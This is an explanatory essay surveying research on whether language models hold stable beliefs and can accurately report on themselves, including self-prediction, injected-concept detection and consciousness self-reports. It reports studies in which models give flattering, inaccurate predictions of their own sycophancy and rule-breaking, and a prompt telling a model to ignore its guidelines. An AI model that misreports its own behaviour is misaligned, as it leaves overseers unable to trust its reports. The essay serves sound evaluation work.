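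The models often gave inconsistent answers about the same situation. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but a gut feeling makes her believe it isn't. When asked what she would say, most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". When asked separately what could lead someone to say that sentence, the same models accepted Robin's situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning switched on, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own predictions had ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%.

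The reasoning traces suggest that the models use a simpler method. When the prompt gave no further context, 70% of the traces cited a rule about assertion, or named Moore's paradox, and then rejected the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers who make assertions. Their success with the worksheet shows that the rule they learned is at least fairly flexible. In the walkway case, the listener's answer is arguably the better one, because by Zheng and colleagues' own account Robin could properly say the odd sentence there, and the models were mistaken in predicting that she wouldn't.

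The experiment is about Robin's assertions, so it doesn't show whether a model's own assertions express beliefs. A model could know that assertions are supposed to express beliefs, and apply Moore's rule perfectly to other speakers, without having stable beliefs of its own. It could still say that spiders give live birth in one chat and deny it in the next.

### Facts, opinions and close calls

A model's answers are much more stable on some topics than on others. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the representations of basic science hardly changed while those of the disputed topic reversed. The models in *Confident but Conflicted* resisted clearly false health claims better than debatable ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) links stability to familiarity in its title, and tests the link by comparing facts with fictional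 and synthetic statements. So when a capable current model contradicts itself about a well-known fact, a reasonable first guess is that it has a stable belief but reported it wrongly. For an obscure fact, such as the release date of the Tamil film, the model more likely has no settled belief.

Opinions are harder to classify, because Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition doesn't apply to them. They point out that researchers can't test a probe on claims such as "humans have free will", because nobody has correct answers to check it against, even though people often most want to know what a model thinks about such claims. A researcher has to train the probe on settled facts and assume that it measures the same thing for opinions. The reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' study make that assumption risky.

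A model can also have a stable belief behind contradictory answers when the choice is close. If the model in the hiring example always gives Applicant A a 60% chance of being the better choice, its consistent view is that the two are nearly equal, and each reply misreports that view by arguing as if the choice were clear. The manager could check this by rewording the CVs and swapping their order many times. If the split stays near 60/40, the model has a stable assessment of the applicants. If it recommends whoever comes first 90% of the time, its answer depends mostly on the order, and there is little reason to think it had a view of the applicants at all.

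## What a model's reports about itself reveal

The manager could ask the model whether the order of the CVs affects its recommendations, instead of swapping them many times. The model would probably give a sensible answer, but a stranger might give the same one, as happened in Nisbett and Wilson's *Rabbit, Run* experiment. Researchers therefore judge a model's reports about itself by whether they are more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

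### The test for privileged access

A report is evidence of privileged access if it predicts the model's behaviour or state better than an outsider could from the same evidence. Suppose a model predicts which applicant it would recommend for each of 1,000 new pairs of CVs, and the manager then checks the predictions in fresh chats:

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the applicant listed first | 70% |
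| Another model that has studied this model's past choices | 78% |
| The model itself, after studying the same choices | 84% |

The model's advantage is

$$84 - \max(78, 70) = 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Only those six points suggest privileged access. If the model had scored 78%, its predictions would still have been useful, but the manager could have got equally good ones from the other model.

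With only 100 pairs, the same gap could easily be luck. For example, the model alone might be right on 12 pairs and the outsider alone on 6. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 24% of the time, while a split of 120 to 60 would almost never happen.

The result also depends on the outsider, because a weak one makes any model look introspective. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that recorded their temperature while they slept, and correctly says they have a fever. This doesn't meet the requirement, because anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

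In one study, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Researchers later repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

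Asking a model to report its temperature setting can show that a plausible self-report is empty, but it's a poor test of whether models can introspect at all. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the model's activations contain no record of the setting except through the tokens already chosen.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with other models' predictions of it, using models from 2024 and earlier. For example, they might ask a model which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and separately ask what the second letter of its answer to that question would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

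Binder and colleagues tested how well language models could predict their own behaviour. At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of questions it hadn't trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

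"Looking Inward" suggests that the model may work out its answer internally and then read off that answer's second letter. Llama would have an advantage in predicting its own answers because it can run its own computation. This doesn't require the model to know anything about its general character. It also fits the models' failure to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories, which they can't work out in full before writing the first word.

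Later tests have had conflicting results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. It points out that researchers need to control for how similar two models are, since similar models can predict each other well without introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that a model's judgements in that study matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models', and it calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

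*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in every model family it tested, a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But the other model always came from a different family, and may have reached that answer for different reasons. Using a closely related model instead would be a stricter test, and would help to separate the effect of self-knowledge from that of similarity between models.

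Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, training each model once on its own record and once on the other's. In both cases, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own, though both models are small.

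### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could report something that an outsider could not have learned from the conversation up to that point. He told the models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, injected one of 50 concepts in some trials, and asked whether they had detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

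Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the commercial versions of Claude reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although a model with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could easily produce that result. An outsider who read only the prompt couldn't have known which trials had an injection, so the result passes the behavioural version of the test. Whether it meets Song and colleagues' standard is less clear, because a probe on the activations that takes little compute might detect the injection more reliably than the model does.

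Lindsey ruled out two simpler explanations. The injections hadn't just made the model more agreeable, because they didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just so it could talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded 18% of the time.

Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successful reports often included details that nobody can check, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense". When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

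Lindsey also distinguishes a model's awareness of a concept from the concept's direct effect on its output. If an injection of "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may not have noticed anything. To answer whether it detects a thought, the model must first register that something is unusual. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence, since he didn't find the representation that does the noticing.

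*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how open-weight models detect concepts injected into their activations. In Gemma 3 27B, some features respond to the injection and suppress others that produce a default "no". Largely separate parts of the model, in later layers, identify the concept. This fits the suggestion in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models mainly detect something irregular. The ability may have wider use, though, because *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the same components help trained models report signals that arise within the model.

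The ability seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better. Before chat training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The researchers then tested OLMo 3.1 32B at its published training stages. It couldn't distinguish injections from ordinary trials after training on example conversations, but it could after direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training.

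Researchers repeated a model's preference training in several ways to see what affected its ability to detect changes in its activations. With normal preference pairs, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. The difference almost disappeared when they shuffled the labels marking which reply was better, and when they trained only on the better replies, false alarms were more common than detections. The subject of the training data had little effect. It isn't obvious why learning to compare replies should help a model detect such changes.

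Chat training also seems to hide some of the ability to detect injected concepts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. But the model both detected an injection and named the concept correctly in only 24.1% of trials, so it got the concept wrong in most of its detections.

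### Predicting general tendencies

People usually want to know about a model's tendencies rather than details such as the second letter of its answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies. It used six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. Its nine behavioural tests covered sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules, among other things.

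The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it rewarded a model for predicting where it was most likely to give in, rather than how often it did so overall. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject and so received no credit.

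They compared these predictions with answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and with other models' predictions about themselves. These are the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour:

| What the predictor saw | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
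| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped predict the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself didn't. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53.

The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so it doesn't necessarily show that other models predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does. In a more direct comparison, a model's answers correlated only slightly more strongly with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

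This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, but on two tests of tool-using agents, much of the variation was specific to each model. On both, the models' answers about themselves beat their answers about AI in general by about 0.2. Other models' answers did about as well, though, so even this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six tests where a high rate was harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models' self-reports were no more accurate on the tests that allowed a comparison, though the results don't rule out a modest improvement.

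Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues' findings. A model can compute a single answer while predicting what that answer will be, but it can't get the rate at which it gives in across hundreds of conversations from any single computation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it relies instead on what it has learned about AI assistants in general. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar, using theories about people.

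### Saying what would change the answer

A model's explanation of its answer implies a prediction about how it would answer if the question were different. If a model says it recommended Applicant A because of her experience, it should be less likely to recommend her without it. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open-weight models to edit a question so that their answer would change to a specified one, then gave each model its edited question.

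In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

Most models gave the target answer on less than 10% of the maths problems, though they did much better on several other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. In maths, they gave the target answer far more often when the earlier request was still in the context. A user who checks an explanation in the same chat may therefore get a misleadingly good result, because the context includes the answer the model is supposed to give.

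Both the failures and the successes are weak evidence about self-knowledge. The maths task requires a model to design a problem with a particular answer, and Llama got both the arithmetic and its prediction wrong. Turning a positive film review into a negative one would change almost any model's answer. A better test would have another model also write edits and compare how often each model's edits worked.

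### One model, three descriptions of itself

Models' statements about consciousness are harder still to check, because nobody can measure whether they are right. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked where such statements come from, using small models whose developers had published their training stages and data. A version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters described itself in three incompatible ways:

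| Request | Most common reply | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it is conscious | It is not | 23 of 25 |
| Ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | It is conscious | 19 of 25 |
| Write a diary entry as itself | A human day, such as a jog through a park | 24 of 25 |

Asking a model for a diary is close to inviting it to write fiction, and telling it to ignore guidelines hints at the desired answer. But smaller changes also mattered. When Šekrst asked only for a one-word answer without hedging, denials fell to 15 of 25 and claims of consciousness rose from 2 to 9. Answers this sensitive to wording also lack the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

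She traced the denials to training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a stand-in for OLMo's original training text, but 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations it was later trained on. People had therefore chosen to train the model on text in which such statements were much more common.

Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence for what it says only if it is about the system that produced it and the reported state helped to produce it. She acknowledges that tracing the words to training doesn't rule out such a state, since people also learn the words they use for feelings. But it removes a reason to trust the report, whether the model claims or denies consciousness, so a model trained to say it isn't conscious provides no evidence by saying so. Her measurements cover only very small models, and a current commercial model may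 describe itself more consistently.

### Whether to call it introspection

Some philosophers would accept even limited self-monitoring as introspection. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish say a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states and can use those representations to control its behaviour. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who ran the original temperature study, require that the system describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that these definitions are far too broad.

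She first objects that introspection needs a subject who persists while introspecting, whereas a chat is a series of separate computations, possibly in different data centres. A fictional diary can also be full of reflections although its supposed author doesn't exist. But it isn't clear why reporting a momentary state should require much persistence. Someone with severe amnesia can still say they are in pain. Models also carry stored calculations from one part of a conversation to the next, as G. and Lindsey's experiments on prefills showed.

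Zakharova also argues that introspection can't be mistaken about whose state it is. Someone who sees a stained shirt in a mirror may wrongly think it is their own, but someone who feels a headache can't wonder whose it is. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence could make the first kind of mistake, because another model might have written the sentence. The objection is weaker against concept injection, where the model has no such text to read. But Opus 4.1 claimed a planted word as its own after Lindsey altered its activations, so access to internal states doesn't prevent mistakes about authorship.

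Finally, she points out that self-monitoring is common. A laptop measures its own temperature and slows down when it gets too hot, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that a laptop's temperature isn't a mental state. They would then have to say which of a language model's activations are mental states, and that question is no easier to settle.

Song and colleagues' definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a report, because it depends on whether the report provides information they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. A model could meet that standard without a persistent self, and having one doesn't guarantee that a person would meet it.

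### How to read a self-report

The manager can start by asking the same question in several ways, each in a new chat. If the answer changes with the wording, it isn't reliable evidence about the model. Consistent answers can be unreliable too, as when Llama predicted 0% every time. Asking which of two situations is more likely to go wrong can also help. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, this raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. Asking about AI agents in general also removes much of the flattery.

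The next step is to compare the report with the model's behaviour. If the model reports that the order of the CVs doesn't matter, the manager can swap them and count the recommendations. Admissions of fault, such as DeepSeek V4's confessions of stereotyping in Lee's study, need the same check. When direct testing is impossible, measurements of similar models are probably a better guide than the model's own report.

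Researchers can test a model's stated reason by removing what it cites and asking again. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a mistake Gemma 3 27B made about a short program. Its function, `randomNum(max, min)`, returns a whole number from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, often as 2 to 9. When they renamed the two inputs `a` and `b` and left the calculation unchanged, the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused nearly all the errors.

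In the hiring example, the manager could delete Applicant A's eight years of experience from the CV and run each version 30 times. If A's share of the recommendations falls from 60% to 10%, the experience mattered. If it stays at 60%, the stated reason may have made no difference, or another strength in A's CV may have been enough, so the manager should try removing that too. The manager should also change something irrelevant, such as A's street address. If that changes A's share just as much, the fall after deleting the experience is weak evidence that the stated reason was the real one.
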